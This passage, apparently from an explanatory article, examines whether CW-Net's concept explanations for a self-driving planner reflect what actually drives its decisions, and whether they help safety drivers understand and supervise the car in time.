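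| | CW-Net | Redesigned version | Expected if all concepts mattered equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft (two of four concepts present) | 50.0% | 94.5% | 50% |
| Racing game (one of three concepts present) | 33.1% | 89.8% | 33% |

CW-Net identified concepts correctly at least 90 percent of the time, but the concepts that were present affected its decisions no more than if the effect had been spread evenly over all the concepts. Recognising concepts accurately therefore doesn't ensure that the right ones determine the decision.

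This is possible because the concept estimates are numbers, and even small differences in their values can carry information. For example, the display might show a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" when a change in "close to cyclist" from 2 to 4 percent was what changed the decision. Every influence on the score would still have passed through the concepts, as designed, but the driver would be looking at the wrong concept.

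Rountree and colleagues largely solved the problem by changing the design so that an absent concept contributes almost nothing, and by adding training that penalises the model when absent concepts still affect its output. The redesigned version may reproduce expert driving less accurately. In the racing game, its average squared error was about 28 times as high as CW-Net's, although both completed the track. The team did not test Motional's planner, which uses different concepts and far more data. The result is a reason to run the same test on that planner, but it is not evidence that the planner's display misled the safety driver.

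### Do people understand the car better?

Kenny and colleagues also tested CW-Net's explanations on 120 people online. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken belief about why the car behaved as it did. Their average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, a very large effect (d = 1.58). If the ratings follow bell curves, there is about an 87 percent chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the explanations would agree less with the mistaken belief than one who did not.

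The result shows that people will give up an obvious but wrong idea when a display suggests something else. This helps them if the display is right, but with a precision of 23 percent, it often won't be. People who readily accept its correction near the cone may also accept a wrong one elsewhere. Testing this would require cases in which the driver's first idea was correct and the concept was misleading.

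The 120-person result comes from the preprint, and accounts of the *Nature* version describe different online studies. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, using data from 99 people who passed attention checks. The researchers reported that explanations improved people's predictions of what the car would do, including during surprising events.

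Asking participants to predict the car's behaviour is a better test than asking whether they agree with one mistaken belief, because they have to apply what they have learned. Comparing the concepts with speed and steering information is also fairer than comparing them with no extra information, since any added display might make people pay more attention. But predicting a car's behaviour on a computer screen is very different from supervising it on a road.

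MIT News mentions road tests only on a private track, while Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, a person was driving the car manually when the team recorded the public-road scenes for the 99-person study. The study can therefore show how well people interpret real traffic scenes, but not how a safety driver would use the display while supervising the car in traffic.

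Fluent explanations from a language model may make errors harder to catch, but the evidence from outside driving is mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students difficult questions and an AI's answers, four in ten of which were wrong. On visual puzzles, students who also saw the AI's explanation replaced a wrong answer with the right one 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw a probability for each option. The differences among the four kinds of support were not significant (p = 0.055), and the explanations and probabilities came from different AI models. On written logic questions, AI explanations worked best. Students corrected 47.5 percent of errors when they saw an explanation, compared with 27.5 percent when they saw only the answer.

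### Would the driver know in time?

The tests of CW-Net did not measure takeover rates or reaction times, or establish whether drivers can understand the display early enough to act on it. MIT News suggests that the safety driver could slow down or take manual control sooner around cyclists. This is plausible once the driver knows about the fault, but it doesn't show what would happen on the first encounter or without the emergency brakes.

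According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of situations and with only one type of planner. It says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in two seconds. A driver who spends those two seconds working out whether 30 percent is low for "close to cyclist" may lose more by looking away from the road than they gain from the display.

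The cyclist case suggests a use for CW-Net that depends less on speed. The driver saw the car stop several times, noticed that the concept's value stayed low and changed their behaviour from then on. Like the delayed explanations in Matsuo's experiment, CW-Net might help by correcting a driver's mental model between emergencies. Engineers could also study the recorded concepts after a drive, when distraction is no longer a concern.

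A simulator experiment could test both uses. Drivers with and without the display would first meet several cyclists while emergency braking hid the planner's fault. Emergency braking would then be switched off for one more cyclist. When the drivers braked would show whether they had learned about the fault early enough. The experiment should also include drivers whose planner responds to cyclists correctly. If these drivers braked just as often, the display would only have made them nervous around cyclists.
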